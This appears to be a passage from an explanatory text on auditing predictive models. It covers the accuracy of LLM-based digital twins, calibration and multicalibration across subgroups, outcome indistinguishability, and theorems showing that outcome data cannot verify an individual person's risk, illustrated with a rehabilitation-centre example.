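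One of their examples is a Reddit comment criticizing laws that restrict what women can do with their bodies. When the profile described a woman, Llama 3.1 70B gave an 84% probability to the answer "not offensive at all", compared with 12% when it described a man. Two of the four women who had rated the comment gave that answer, and the other two found the comment more offensive. Four raters are too few to establish what women think of the comment, but the model was far more certain than their ratings justified.

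Giving a model more facts about a person doesn't reliably help, as one might expect, since models tend to use only one or two of the characteristics in a profile. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested five small models with every combination of the recorded facts about raters, up to nine facts. The models usually agreed with the raters most when given one to three facts, and less when given the full set.

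Part of this pattern comes from chance. Eight facts can form 56 different sets of three but only one set of eight, so the best set of three is more likely to score high by luck. But luck can't explain the politeness ratings, for which four of the five models did best with no facts. Adding the rater's race lowered one model's agreement score from 0.349 to 0.252.

### People who differ from the average

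A digital twin, a model that answers as a particular person, is most useful for people who are unlike the average, since the average already works fairly well for everyone else. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* with 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test that scores five traits from 1 to 5. GPT-4 and three smaller models read each user's posts and filled in a 60-item questionnaire as that user.

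The researchers compared the results with several predictions that used no information about the user, including a random draw from the scores of a large internet sample, the average of that sample, the midpoint of the scale, and the same models without the posts. On openness to experience, GPT-4 did better than the random draw, with an average error of 0.50 points compared with 0.68, but two of the smaller models were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts.

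The researchers split the users by their true openness scores. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Half of these users scored 4.25 or higher, so a model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce the same pattern. On most traits, the models did better in the middle of the range than at the extremes, where their answers often shifted toward the average.

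An auditor should copy the split but improve two details. A random draw is a weak baseline. If scores follow a bell curve, a random guess from the curve misses by about 40% more, on average, than always guessing the centre. Sorting people by the score being predicted also makes any model look bad at the extremes, because a good forecast from limited information is closer to the average than the true score is. Sorting by an earlier measurement of the same trait avoids this.

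Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's five actual scores instead of the posts. GPT-4 turned these scores into fitting answers for extraversion and neuroticism, even for people with very high or very low scores, but the other models did so much less reliably. If a model can't answer like a very shy person when the prompt describes her as very shy, collecting more of her posts won't make it answer like her. The models are old by now, and a quarter of 125 users is only about 31 people, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about newer products, but the test is easy to repeat.

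Twins also tend not to reproduce people's ignorance and odd choices. In one of the classic experiments that Zhang and Ma repeated, people estimate how many countries there are in Africa. The model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct number, 54, for 99.95% of its twins. In another experiment, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but with five of the models, only 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused. Twins that nearly all make the sensible choice are of little use for predicting which patients will refuse.

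### Where personal data helped

Kinzinger and Hartmann found a much larger gain from personal data. They studied 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed households since 1984. For each person, they set aside 183 questions and gave three models up to 766 of the person's other answers. Qwen 3's best correlation across people was 0.59, compared with 0.30 when the same set-up had only demographic facts. In a separate comparison, its accuracy rose from about 0.65 with no personal data to 0.76 with all the answers, several times the gain at Columbia.

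Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German survey reveals more about individuals than the Columbia questionnaire does. The choice of test questions probably matters too. They picked theirs at random from the same survey, so the twin had often been given the person's answer to a closely related question. Someone who has reported paying rent, for example, is unlikely to report mortgage payments. They removed near-duplicate questions, but that doesn't remove links of this kind. The Columbia twins, by contrast, had to answer questions from new studies. The German result is therefore good evidence that a twin can fill gaps in a questionnaire, but weaker evidence that it can answer questions on a new subject.

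In the same study, adding personal data raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the third of questions the model had found hardest without it, but by only 2.2 points on the easiest third, where the most common answer was usually right anyway. Giving the model a person's raw answers also worked better than giving it a written summary of them. For example, one woman chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. The summary included only that she does not get annoyed, not how strongly she had rejected the statement.

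*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain on a narrower task. In the study, 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 each rated ten messages about quitting on five-point scales. Each smoker's digital twin, a language model given the smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages, predicted the ratings of the other three. The best twins gave the exact rating 45% to 49% of the time, depending on which quality the smokers were rating. Language models without the earlier ratings were exactly right at most 39% of the time, and conventional statistical models at most 38%. When the researchers reduced the scale to negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

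This is a real gain on ratings that the twins hadn't seen. But only the twins received the person's earlier ratings, and people use rating scales differently. Some often choose the ends and others stay near the middle, as Han and colleagues note. If a smoker has called five of seven messages "good", we can predict without a language model that she will call the next one "good" too. An auditor should add a baseline that repeats each person's most common rating. A twin that beats this baseline can probably tell which messages suit the person, which is what someone choosing messages for them needs to know.

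People who build twins have reasonable replies to the disappointing results. Han and colleagues point out that people are inconsistent too, with earlier studies finding about 81% agreement between a person's answers on two occasions. They also argue that choosing a message may only require knowing whether someone will like it, not the exact rating. Peng and colleagues expect the objection that twins will improve as language models do. There are some signs of this. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newer models that Zhang and Ma tested, reproduced 11 of 16 known effects in human judgment, while the other models reproduced five to seven. But the correlations across people remained weak.

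### Designing the audit

Suppose a vendor offers the rehabilitation centre a twin of each patient, so staff can ask the twin which discharge plan the patient would accept. The tester should write new questions after the vendor has built the twins, and put them to both the patients and the twins. Old questions are risky because the model's training data may have discussed them. The Columbia twins strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, in a well-known experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same effect.

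For each patient, the tester runs the model with the full file, with only demographic facts, with no file, and with the file of another patient of the same age and sex. The last run is a swap test, which also shows any gain that comes only from having a long file in the prompt. If the file contains earlier answers to similar questions, the tester also scores a rule that repeats those answers.

The main results should be the squared error and the correlation across people for each question. The tester should also compare the spread of the twins' answers with the spread of the patients' answers, because twins whose answers hardly vary can't represent a varied group of patients.

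Asking some of the patients the same questions again two weeks later shows how well a twin could do at best. If the patients' two sets of answers correlate at only 0.6, a twin that reaches 0.5 is very good. A vendor who divides a twin's score by the patients' consistency should do the same for the demographics-only version, as in the comparison of 83% with 74% for Park's twins.

The test also needs enough patients. The margin of error for a weak correlation is about 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of people. With 100 patients it is 0.2, too wide to distinguish the Columbia twins' 0.197 from zero. Detecting a correlation of that size on a single question takes about 200 people. Distinguishing it from the demographic twins' 0.145 would probably take a thousand or more, so it is better to average over many questions, as the Columbia team did.

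The tester should also report which patients the twins are less accurate for. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views. If the same is true at the rehabilitation centre, staff who rely on the twins will misjudge the wishes of poorer and less educated patients more often, even if the average accuracy is good.

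## Checking calibration within subgroups

The Columbia twins were less accurate for poorer and less educated people, which their average score did not show. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022) give a starker example in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*. Suppose a tenth of a lender's applicants belong to a low-income minority, 40% of whom would repay. A model that rejects everyone in the minority and is wrong about only 1% of other applicants has an overall error rate of just under 5%, but it is wrong about 40% of the minority.

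A model can look calibrated overall even if its forecasts are too low for one group and too high for another, because the errors can cancel. *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of systems that pick out high-risk patients for extra care. The systems' calibration errors differed by race, so a hospital that offers extra care above a certain score could give one group less of it than another group with the same needs.

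### Comparing forecasts with outcomes group by group

To find such errors, an auditor lists the groups and compares each group's average forecast with the share of its members who had the outcome. Here is the comparison for the age-group model.

| Group | Patients | Average forecast | Still need care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 500 | 60% | 60% |
| Younger | 500 | 20% | 20% |
| Complication | 500 | 40% | 55% |
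| No complication | 500 | 40% | 25% |

The model is calibrated within age groups, but not within groups defined by whether patients have a complication. It forecasts that 200 of the 500 patients with a complication will need care, but 275 do. For the 500 without one, its forecast is 75 too high, so the total is right.

Comparing averages isn't enough, because the decoy model has the right average in both age groups although its forecasts of 80% are too high. The auditor therefore has to compare forecasts with outcomes at each forecast level within each group. A model has subgroup calibration if the two match at every level, so that, for example, about 30% of the people in a group who receive a forecast of 30% turn out positive.

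A model that is calibrated within a group has no calibration error there, so by Murphy's formula its squared error is no higher than if it had forecast the group's average for everyone. It may be no lower either, because a model that gives every member the group's average also passes the check. A lender could use such a model to look fair while turning away the members of a poor group who would certainly repay. An auditor can catch this only by also checking calibration in smaller groups within the group.

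### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this as a requirement called multicalibration. The definition uses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance α. A model is α-calibrated on a group if, at every forecast level, the forecast is within α of the average true probability of the members who receive it. The auditor may leave out up to a fraction α of the group, because some forecast levels have too few people to check. The model is α-multicalibrated if it is α-calibrated on every group in the collection. "True probability" here means the probability given all the information available to the model, so for the rehabilitation patients it is the rate for their combination of age and complication.

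The collection can be enormous. It might include every group defined by four recorded facts, such as women over 80 with diabetes who live alone, even if no one has thought of that group.

The same researchers gave an algorithm that produces such a model. In outline, it does the following.

1. Give everyone a starting forecast. Their version starts at 50%, but one can also start from an existing model.
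2. Look for a group and a forecast level at which the forecast differs from the actual rate by more than the tolerance, ignoring combinations with too few people.
3. Shift the forecasts of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such combination remains.

Starting from the age-group model, with "complication" and "no complication" as the groups, the procedure makes four corrections.

| Group and forecast level | Patients | Old forecast | New forecast | Squared error afterwards |
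|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Age-group model) | | | | 0.2000 |
| Complication, 60% | 250 | 60% | 80% | 0.1900 |
| No complication, 60% | 250 | 60% | 40% | 0.1800 |
| Complication, 20% | 250 | 20% | 30% | 0.1775 |
| No complication, 20% | 250 | 20% | 10% | 0.1750 |

The result is the detailed model. The list of groups did not need to include "older patients with a complication", because the older patients were already the ones with a forecast of 60%. Ordinary recalibration would have changed nothing, because the age-group model was already calibrated overall.

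### Why the corrections stop

When a forecast differs from a group's actual rate, the group's average squared error rises by the square of the difference. If *m* people receive the same forecast and it is off by *d*, correcting it lowers their total squared error by *md*². In the first correction, *m* is 250 and *d* is 0.2, so the total falls by 10, or 0.01 per patient at the centre.

Correcting the predictions for one group can worsen calibration in an overlapping group, so the procedure may have to correct the same people's predictions several times. It never returns to an earlier set of predictions, though, because every correction lowers the average squared error. If the auditor ignores gaps under 5 points and combinations with under 1% of the patients, each correction lowers that error by at least 0.05² × 0.01 = 0.000025. If the error starts at 0.20, there can be at most 8,000 corrections,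 because it can't fall below zero.

This argument also shows that correcting calibration within subgroups doesn't reduce accuracy, at least when the developer knows the actual rates. With real records she has only estimates, and the procedure makes those rates harder to estimate. Each correction changes which people share a forecast, so what she checks next depends on what earlier checks found. If she keeps checking the same thousand records, she will end up correcting chance patterns.

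Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deal with this by restricting what the algorithm learns from the records. It submits its current forecast for a set of people and learns only whether the forecast is close enough and, if it isn't, an approximate rate for that set. They borrow methods from differential privacy, which adds noise to answers so that no single record affects them much. An auditor can take the simpler precaution of using records that the correction procedure never used.

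### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, approach the same requirement from the auditor's side. A computer simulates outcomes from the model's forecasts, so a patient with a forecast of 60% is assigned "still needs care" with a probability of 60%. The auditor then applies a test, meaning any rule that takes a patient's file and an outcome and returns yes or no. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test in the class, the rates of yes on real and simulated outcomes differ by at most some small ε.

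One such test returns yes if the file records a complication and the patient still needs care. It returns yes for 27.5% of patients on the real outcomes, but for only about 20% on outcomes simulated from the age-group model. This 7.5-point difference shows that the age-group model's simulated outcomes don't match the real ones. On outcomes simulated from the detailed model, the test returns yes for 27.5% of patients, the same as on the real outcomes.

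How much a test can detect depends on how much of the model the auditor can see. Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits forecasts of five-year survival at four levels of access to the model.

| Access | What the board sees | What passing amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| None | Patients' files with outcomes, real or simulated | Correct average forecasts in each group |
| Sample | Also the forecast for each of these patients | Multicalibration |
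| Oracle | Also the forecast for any patient the board makes up | A stricter standard than multicalibration |
| Code | Also the program itself | The strictest standard |

The decoy illustrates the first two. If the board can test only by age, without seeing the forecasts, the decoy passes, because 300 older patients need care in the real data and about 300 do in the simulation. If the board can see the forecasts, it can also count the patients who received a forecast of 80% and need care. These patients make up 20% of all patients in the simulation but 15% in reality.

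A theorem links these tests to multicalibration. For any class of tests, there is a closely related collection of groups such that any model that is multicalibrated on those groups passes the tests at the sample level. The reverse also holds. If the tests are quick to run, group membership is also quick to compute.

Passing at the top two levels is much harder. A model that passes at the sample level need only be somewhat more complex than the tests. Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions about what computers can do efficiently, that this is no longer true once the tests can query the model freely. They take this as scientific support for the political demand that auditors of risk scores used in courts be able to run the program, not only read its past forecasts. The paired edits and swap tests also require running the model. The documents UnitedHealth has to hand over about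 nH Predict give an auditor less than the board gets at the lowest level.

### What multicalibration costs in data

A developer who wants calibration alone can forecast the overall average for everyone, so she has only one rate to estimate. Getting the error down to ε then takes a number of records proportional to 1/ε². *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration takes a number proportional to 1/ε³ if the number of groups grows as ε shrinks, even very slowly.

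| Error ε | 1/ε² (calibration) | 1/ε³ (multicalibration) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These figures show how the number of records needed grows as the error shrinks. They are not sample sizes, because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that could be large. Reducing the error from 0.05 to 0.01 takes about 25 times as many records for calibration and about 125 times as many for multicalibration.

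With a fixed list of groups, the exponent stays at 2. The developer can divide people into cells by the groups they belong to and forecast the average of each cell. The rehabilitation patients need only four cells, but ten yes-or-no facts can produce 1,024, so this method is practical only when the list is short.

The error in these results is also easy to misread because it weights each gap by the share of people affected. An error of 0.05 could mean that half of all patients have forecasts 10 percentage points off, or that a tenth of them have forecasts 50 points off. A vendor who reports a small multicalibration error should say whether it is relative to the whole population or to the group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the gap relative to the group, so their method needs more records as the smallest group shrinks. Adding groups has a smaller effect, since going from a thousand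 groups to a million only roughly doubles the number of records needed.

Forecasting more than an average takes even more data. A hospital planning its beds may want to forecast a patient's expected stay, how much it could vary and whether a very long stay is likely. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponent rises to *k* + 2 for *k* linked quantities like these. With all three, an error of 0.05 requires 3.2 million samples instead of 8,000, again ignoring constants.

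The hospital can't avoid this by forecasting the variance alone, because a variance forecast makes sense only alongside a forecast of the average. Suppose half of its patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The correct variance is zero for each half, so every patient receives a forecast of zero, but the length of stay varies across all the patients.

All these figures are for building a model. An auditor checking a finished model on a short list of groups needs far fewer records, and the number depends mostly on the smallest group. For forecasts near 50%, she needs about 200 people to detect a gap of 10 points and about 800 to detect a gap of 5 points. She needs that many for each forecast level within each group that she wants to check separately.

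### Choosing the groups

The auditor should define the groups before she looks at the outcomes, using only facts on record when the model made its forecast. Otherwise, as Hansen and colleagues point out, she can nearly always make an imperfect model fail by grouping together the people it got wrong. For example, the detailed model gives a 40% chance of needing care to the 100 older patients without a complication who turned out to need it. The actual rate in that group is 100%, but nobody could have picked those patients out on the day of admission.

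When two groups' true rates differ, their calibrated forecasts will almost always have different averages, even among cases with the same outcome. Critics of a risk score often present such a difference as proof of bias, which is a similar mistake. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts of an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that her sunny days were as sunny as the other city's but had much higher forecasts of rain. She is right, but the forecasts were still as good as anyone could have made them. Likewise, among patients who recovered by day 14, the detailed model's average forecast was 50% for the older ones and about 19% for the younger ones.

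Most audits start with characteristics such as race, sex and age, and combinations of them. Hansen and colleagues used between 10 and 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, including Black women and married people over 60. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups and had no guidelines for doing so. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) avoids this problem with an algorithm that generates groups automatically from the recorded facts.

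An automatic list helps find groups to check, but it can't replace asking people who know the cases. Judith Sullivan's nurses would have suggested patients with open wounds and patients who can't climb stairs. Such groups belong near the top of the list if the model doesn't receive the fact that defines them, as the age-group model doesn't receive the complication. When a model does receive that fact, training has usually removed most of the group's calibration gap already, because removing it lowers the error.

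The minimum group size should be a number of people, not a percentage. Hansen and colleagues required each group to have at least 0.5% of the records. That is 1,000 people in a dataset of 200,000, but only five at the rehabilitation centre.

### Many groups, one verdict

In a group of 20 people who all received a prediction of 50%, chance alone produces a typical gap of 11 points between the predicted and actual rates. If an auditor ranks groups by their raw gaps, small groups will therefore tend to rank worst. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues for measures based on hypothesis tests and confidence intervals instead, and finds that these encourage developers to gather more data.

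It helps to measure the size of a gap separately from the evidence for it. Tax and colleagues do this without bins. Within a group, they add up outcome minus forecast over each range of forecasts, take the largest total in either direction, and divide its size by the number of people in the group. For the age-group model on patients with a complication, the result is 75/500, or 0.15. To judge the evidence, they divide this by the standard deviation that the group's average outcome would have if the forecasts were right, which is 0.02 here. The ratio is 7.5, while a calibrated model would score about 1.6 on average in a large group.

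The auditor also has to decide how large a gap matters. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tests whether a gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor set in advance. The method computes a lower bound that the true gap exceeds with 95% confidence, and compares it with the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and the observed gap among patients with a complication is 15 points. With the usual approximation, the result depends on the number of these patients.

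| Patients | Observed gap | Lower bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 15 points | 12 points | The gap exceeds the tolerance |
| 50 | 15 points | 4.9 points | There is a gap, but it may be within the tolerance |
| 20 | 15 points | 0 | The data don't establish a gap |

The model is equally wrong in all three rows. A vendor with few patients in a group can therefore truthfully say that an audit found no violation there. To show that the model is within the tolerance, the vendor needs an upper bound on the gap below 5 points, which takes about 220 patients even if the observed gap is zero.

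Tang and colleagues also distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. A regulator about to impose a fine wants few false accusations, so the lower bound suits her. A hospital looking for early signs of trouble would rather investigate a few false alarms than miss a real problem. For screening, Tang and colleagues offer more sensitive tests, which raise more false alarms when the true gap equals the tolerance.

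Checking many groups produces false alarms, just as trying many edits does. Tang and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The auditor ranks the groups from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With 20 groups and a limit of 5%, the threshold is 0.25% for the first group, 0.5% for the second, and so on in equal steps. She flags the last group that meets its threshold and every group ranked above it.

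Their guarantee covers groups that don't overlap, but an older patient with a complication belongs to at least two groups. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead produces lower bounds that hold for all groups at once, overlapping or not. It resamples the records many times to estimate how much the group estimates vary together. It also adjusts for group size, which makes the bounds for small groups usable but loosens those for the largest groups.

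### Findings from real models

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. On tables of personal data, such as income and credit records, models that were well calibrated overall tended to be calibrated in the subgroups too, and applying the algorithms rarely helped. In one task, which used data on about 11,000 people from a survey of medical spending, a simple neural network had a calibration error of 0.086 in its worst group. After the best version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm was applied, that error was 0.104, and accuracy had fallen from 86% to 84%.

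The algorithms helped models that were badly calibrated to begin with. They reduced the error of a naive Bayes model, which treats every fact as independent of the others, from 0.287 to 0.104 on the same task. But isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, reduced it to 0.122 with no tuning. On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02.

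They also found two pitfalls for auditors. On small datasets, the result can depend on how one measures calibration. With ten fixed bins, one correction seemed to reduce a decision tree's worst-group error from 0.26 to 0.16, but a smoothed measure showed almost no change. Reusing the training records for the correction also often increased the worst-group error, by 0.05 to 0.1 for many of the models on one credit dataset.

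Tax and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with MCGrad, which Meta uses in hundreds of its models. A developer gives it the relevant facts but no list of groups. MCGrad trains decision trees on those facts and the model's forecast to find combinations of group and forecast level where the model is wrong. It repeats this on the corrected forecasts until the error on held-back records stops falling. On 11 public datasets, it reduced the worst-group error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In live trials at Meta, it beat a standard recalibration method on 24 of 27 models.

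Tax and colleagues say that this contradicts Hansen and colleagues, but much of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Hansen and colleagues report the size of the worst gap, while Tax and colleagues report the strength of the evidence for it, which grows with the number of records. Tax and colleagues' uncorrected models had an average ratio of 29 on this measure. In a group of a million people with forecasts near 50%, that corresponds to a gap of about 1.5 percentage points. MCGrad's gains were 3% and 4% on the two smallest datasets, which had about 11,000 and 30,000 people, and one of these was the same medical survey. The largest gain, 93%, came on a dataset of 3.2 million. The live trials are still good evidence that the corrections improve forecasts at Meta's scale. A hospital with a few thousand records should probably check the subgroups first and correct only if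 it finds a gap.

### Facts that nobody recorded

Every check so far depends on what the file records. Of the 250 older patients with a complication, 80% still need care on day 14. Suppose half of the 250 have family who can help at home, but the centre doesn't record this. Of those without family help, 95% still need care, compared with 65% of those with it. The detailed model gives all 250 a probability of 80%, which is 15 points too low for patients without family help and 15 points too high for those with it.

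The detailed model still passes every audit. It is calibrated by age, by complication and by both together. The correction algorithm finds nothing to shift, and the simulated outcomes match the real ones on every test based on the file, because the file does not distinguish the two halves. More patients would not help, since even with ten million the auditor could measure the 80% to several decimal places without learning that it combines two very different rates.

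A recorded fact that correlates with family help can partly reveal the pattern. Suppose the file gives marital status, half of these patients are married, and 70% of the married patients have family help, compared with 30% of the others. Then 74% of the married patients and 86% of the unmarried ones need care, so the 80% forecast is 6 points too high for the first group and 6 points too low for the second. With 125 patients in each group, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the auditor would probably miss these errors. A larger centre would find them, and could then ask its staff how marriage is related to recovery.

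Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that if the only attribute on file is membership of a disadvantaged group, multicalibration can't protect the group's qualified members, because nothing in the data identifies them. Multicalibration also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If therapists tend to overlook some patients' need for care, a model can match their findings perfectly in every group and still lead to those patients being discharged too early.

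The centre could start asking about family help. The auditor would then add it to her groups, and the model would fail her check. The algorithm would replace the 80% with 95% and 65%, lowering the squared error from 0.175 to about 0.169. But people within each new group could still have different rates because of another unrecorded fact.

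## Recognising what outcome data cannot settle about one person

Outcome data can't tell an auditor each patient's own chance of needing care, even if she keeps adding facts to the file. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) illustrate this with the weather in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*. Suppose a forecaster knows only the date. In one possible world, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In another, God picked the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the chance of rain is 100% on those days and 0% on the rest. Weather records from the two worlds look the same, with about half the days wet and no pattern in the dates. But the true chance of rain next Tuesday is 50% in the first world and either 0% or 100% in the second.

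The same goes for the 250 older patients with a complication, of whom 200 still needed care on day 14. Each of them may have had an 80% chance of needing it, or 200 may have been bound to need care and the other 50 bound to recover. The centre could tell which was true if it could run the same two weeks again with the same patients, because about 80 of the 250 would have a different outcome in the first case and none would in the second. More admissions don't help, since the share who need care settles at 80% either way. A model that forecasts 80% for all of them also gets an average squared error of 0.16 either way, though the error comes from chance in the first case and from not knowing which patients were bound to need care in the second.

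Dawid proved that good forecasters with the same information must converge, but this doesn't show that outcome data can settle one patient's risk. Roth and colleagues point out that the convergence holds only in the limit of infinitely many cases, so two such forecasters can still disagree substantially on any finite set of cases, including a single patient.

### Why no test can confirm a fixed forecaster

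*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (Zhao, Ma and Ermon, 2020) turns this kind of argument into a theorem about outcomes measured on a scale, such as days in a nursing home. For each person, the forecaster estimates how likely the outcome is to fall at or below each value. It might give Judith Sullivan a 50% chance of leaving by day 17 and a 90% chance by day 30. The forecaster is individually calibrated if these chances are right for each person separately, so that Sullivan herself has a 50% chance of leaving by day 17.

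The theorem has three conditions:

- The forecaster is fixed, so the same file always produces the same forecast.
- Any exact combination of features has probability zero, so no two people in the records are alike.
- The tester assumes nothing about how outcomes depend on features.

A test here is any procedure that takes a forecaster and a finite set of records and returns pass or fail. Suppose a forecaster passes a test 95% of the time in some world, perhaps one where the forecaster is perfect. Zhao and colleagues prove that there is another world, with the same kinds of people, where the forecaster is badly wrong about every one of them and still passes at least 95% of the time.

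The proof builds that other world from the first one. It draws one outcome for every possible person from her true chances, and the resulting list fixes everyone's outcome in the new world. Since nobody appears twice in the records, data collected under a randomly drawn list have the same distribution as data from the original world. The test must therefore pass the forecaster 95% of the time on average over all the lists, so at least one list gives a pass rate of 95% or more.

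In that list's world, Sullivan is certain to stay a fixed number of days, say 17. The forecaster still spreads probability over many possible stays, and her outcome always lands at the same percentile of the forecast, when it should be equally likely to land at any of them. Zhao and colleagues measure the error as the average distance between where outcomes land and an even spread from 0 to 1. For a single fixed point, that distance is at least a quarter, which it reaches when the point is exactly in the middle.

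Liu, Cai and Li (2023), in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, object that this measure makes sense only when outcomes vary continuously, while the proof uses worlds where each outcome is fixed. The objection is fair but doesn't help the tester much, because Zhao and colleagues had already noted that the argument also works if each outcome varies very slightly around its listed value, as it would if Sullivan were certain to leave at some point on day 17.

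The same method of proof rules out a slightly weaker goal, calibration on every large group that could be defined. In the list's world, we can split people into those whose stay turned out longer than the forecast's median and everyone else. At least one of these groups contains at least half the population, and the forecaster is badly wrong about it. Multicalibration avoids this by checking only a collection of groups chosen in advance.

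### Ranges that stay wide

A vendor could give a range instead of an exact number, such as "your chance is between 75% and 85%". *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) works out how wide such a range has to be for yes-or-no outcomes. A method uses the records of *n* patients to compute a range for a new patient, and the range must contain her true probability at least 95% of the time, whatever distribution the data come from. The 95% only has to hold on average over new patients, so the method may do worse for some kinds of patient.

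If exact combinations of features never repeat, the average width of these ranges has a floor that doesn't depend on *n*. Suppose every patient has the same true probability *t*, no higher than 50%, and the ranges may miss it a share α of the time. The floor is 1 − α/(2*t*) when α is smaller than *t*, and *t*/(2α) when α is between *t* and 50%. For *t* above 50%, the same formulas hold with 1 − *t* in place of *t*. With α at 5%, the floors are as follows.

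| True probability of every patient | Smallest possible average width |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95 points |
| 20% or 80% | 87.5 points |
| 10% or 90% | 75 points |
| 5% or 95% | 50 points |
| 1% or 99% | 10 points |

More records narrow the margin of error for a group's rate. With 250 older patients, the margin around 80% is about 5 points, and with a million it is less than a tenth of a point. But if the vendor says the range is for the patient herself and promises that it holds without any assumptions, its average width can't fall below 87.5 points, even with a million records. In the 50% row, no method does better than one that ignores the patient, answering "somewhere between 0% and 100%" 95% of the time and giving an empty range otherwise. Barber also constructed a method whose width approaches the minimum when there is enough data to estimate the probabilities well, so a better proof could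 not raise that minimum much.

This proof also uses a list. It contains a billion people from a world where everyone has an 80% chance of needing care, but each person's outcome has been secretly fixed, with "needs care" for 80% of them and "recovers" for the rest. A sample of 1,000 from the list has at most a one in a thousand chance of including the same person twice, so the records look almost exactly like those from the original world. On the list, the true probabilities are 0% and 100%, and the method is guaranteed to cover those too. Nothing in a patient's file shows which of the two she has, so to meet the guarantee, the method has to include 100% in at least 94% of its ranges and 0% in at least 75%. Because the records don't reveal which world they came from, it has to do the same when everyone's chance really is 80%.

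Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, give a short proof for ranges that are meant to contain the outcome itself, such as the number of days a patient will stay. If stays can last from 0 to 100 days and a method is guaranteed to be right 95% of the time for each exact kind of patient, its ranges must cover at least 95 days on average. If the outcome has no upper limit, the average range is infinitely long. This is because every length of stay could be equally likely for patients with exactly Sullivan's features, with everything else unchanged. The records contain nobody exactly like her, so they would look the same in that case, and the method has to allow for it.

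A guarantee that holds on average over patients is much easier to meet than one that holds for each patient, but a method can meet it by consistently failing some of them. Liu and colleagues give an example in which some cases are harder to predict than others and the method must be right 90% of the time with the narrowest possible ranges. The best solution is always right about the most predictable 90% of cases and always wrong about the other 10%. A vendor who reports 90% coverage and narrow ranges might therefore be selling a model that is always wrong about the patients whose recovery is hardest to predict.

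### Which models the theorems cover

These limits don't apply to the detailed model in the rehabilitation example. It uses only age and complication, so 250 patients share each combination, and an auditor can check its 80% as precisely as she likes. But she is checking the rate for those 250 patients. If the model also used the date of birth, the minute of admission, the blood tests and the nurses' notes, every file would be unique and the theorems would apply. So nobody can verify the individual numbers from the models that most plausibly judge the individual.

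When every person's file is unique, even ordinary calibration is hard to test, because a model may give one patient 73.18% and the next 73.19%, and use each forecast only once. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) study the expected calibration error, the average gap between each forecast and the actual rate among people who receive exactly that forecast. They prove that, when outcomes are noisy, a method can guarantee a small error whatever the true distribution of the data only if it gives most people one of a limited number of distinct forecasts, at most the square of the number of records. This excludes any model whose forecasts vary continuously, such as an ordinary logistic regression.

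They propose a measure that a tester can estimate, the cutoff calibration error. For any range of forecasts, such as everything above 80%, the tester adds up outcome minus forecast over the patients in that range and divides by the number of all patients. The error is the largest such gap, positive or negative, across all ranges. It suits decisions that depend on a threshold, which are the usual kind. For example, people take an umbrella when the chance of rain is high enough. By the formula in their proof, estimating the error to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 200,000 records, which is probably an overestimate.

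### Passing a test without knowing anything

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can also adjust her later forecasts to correct her record. Roth and colleagues recount that Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published an algorithm in 1998 that makes calibrated forecasts without any information about what causes the outcomes. It works for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who knows the algorithm.

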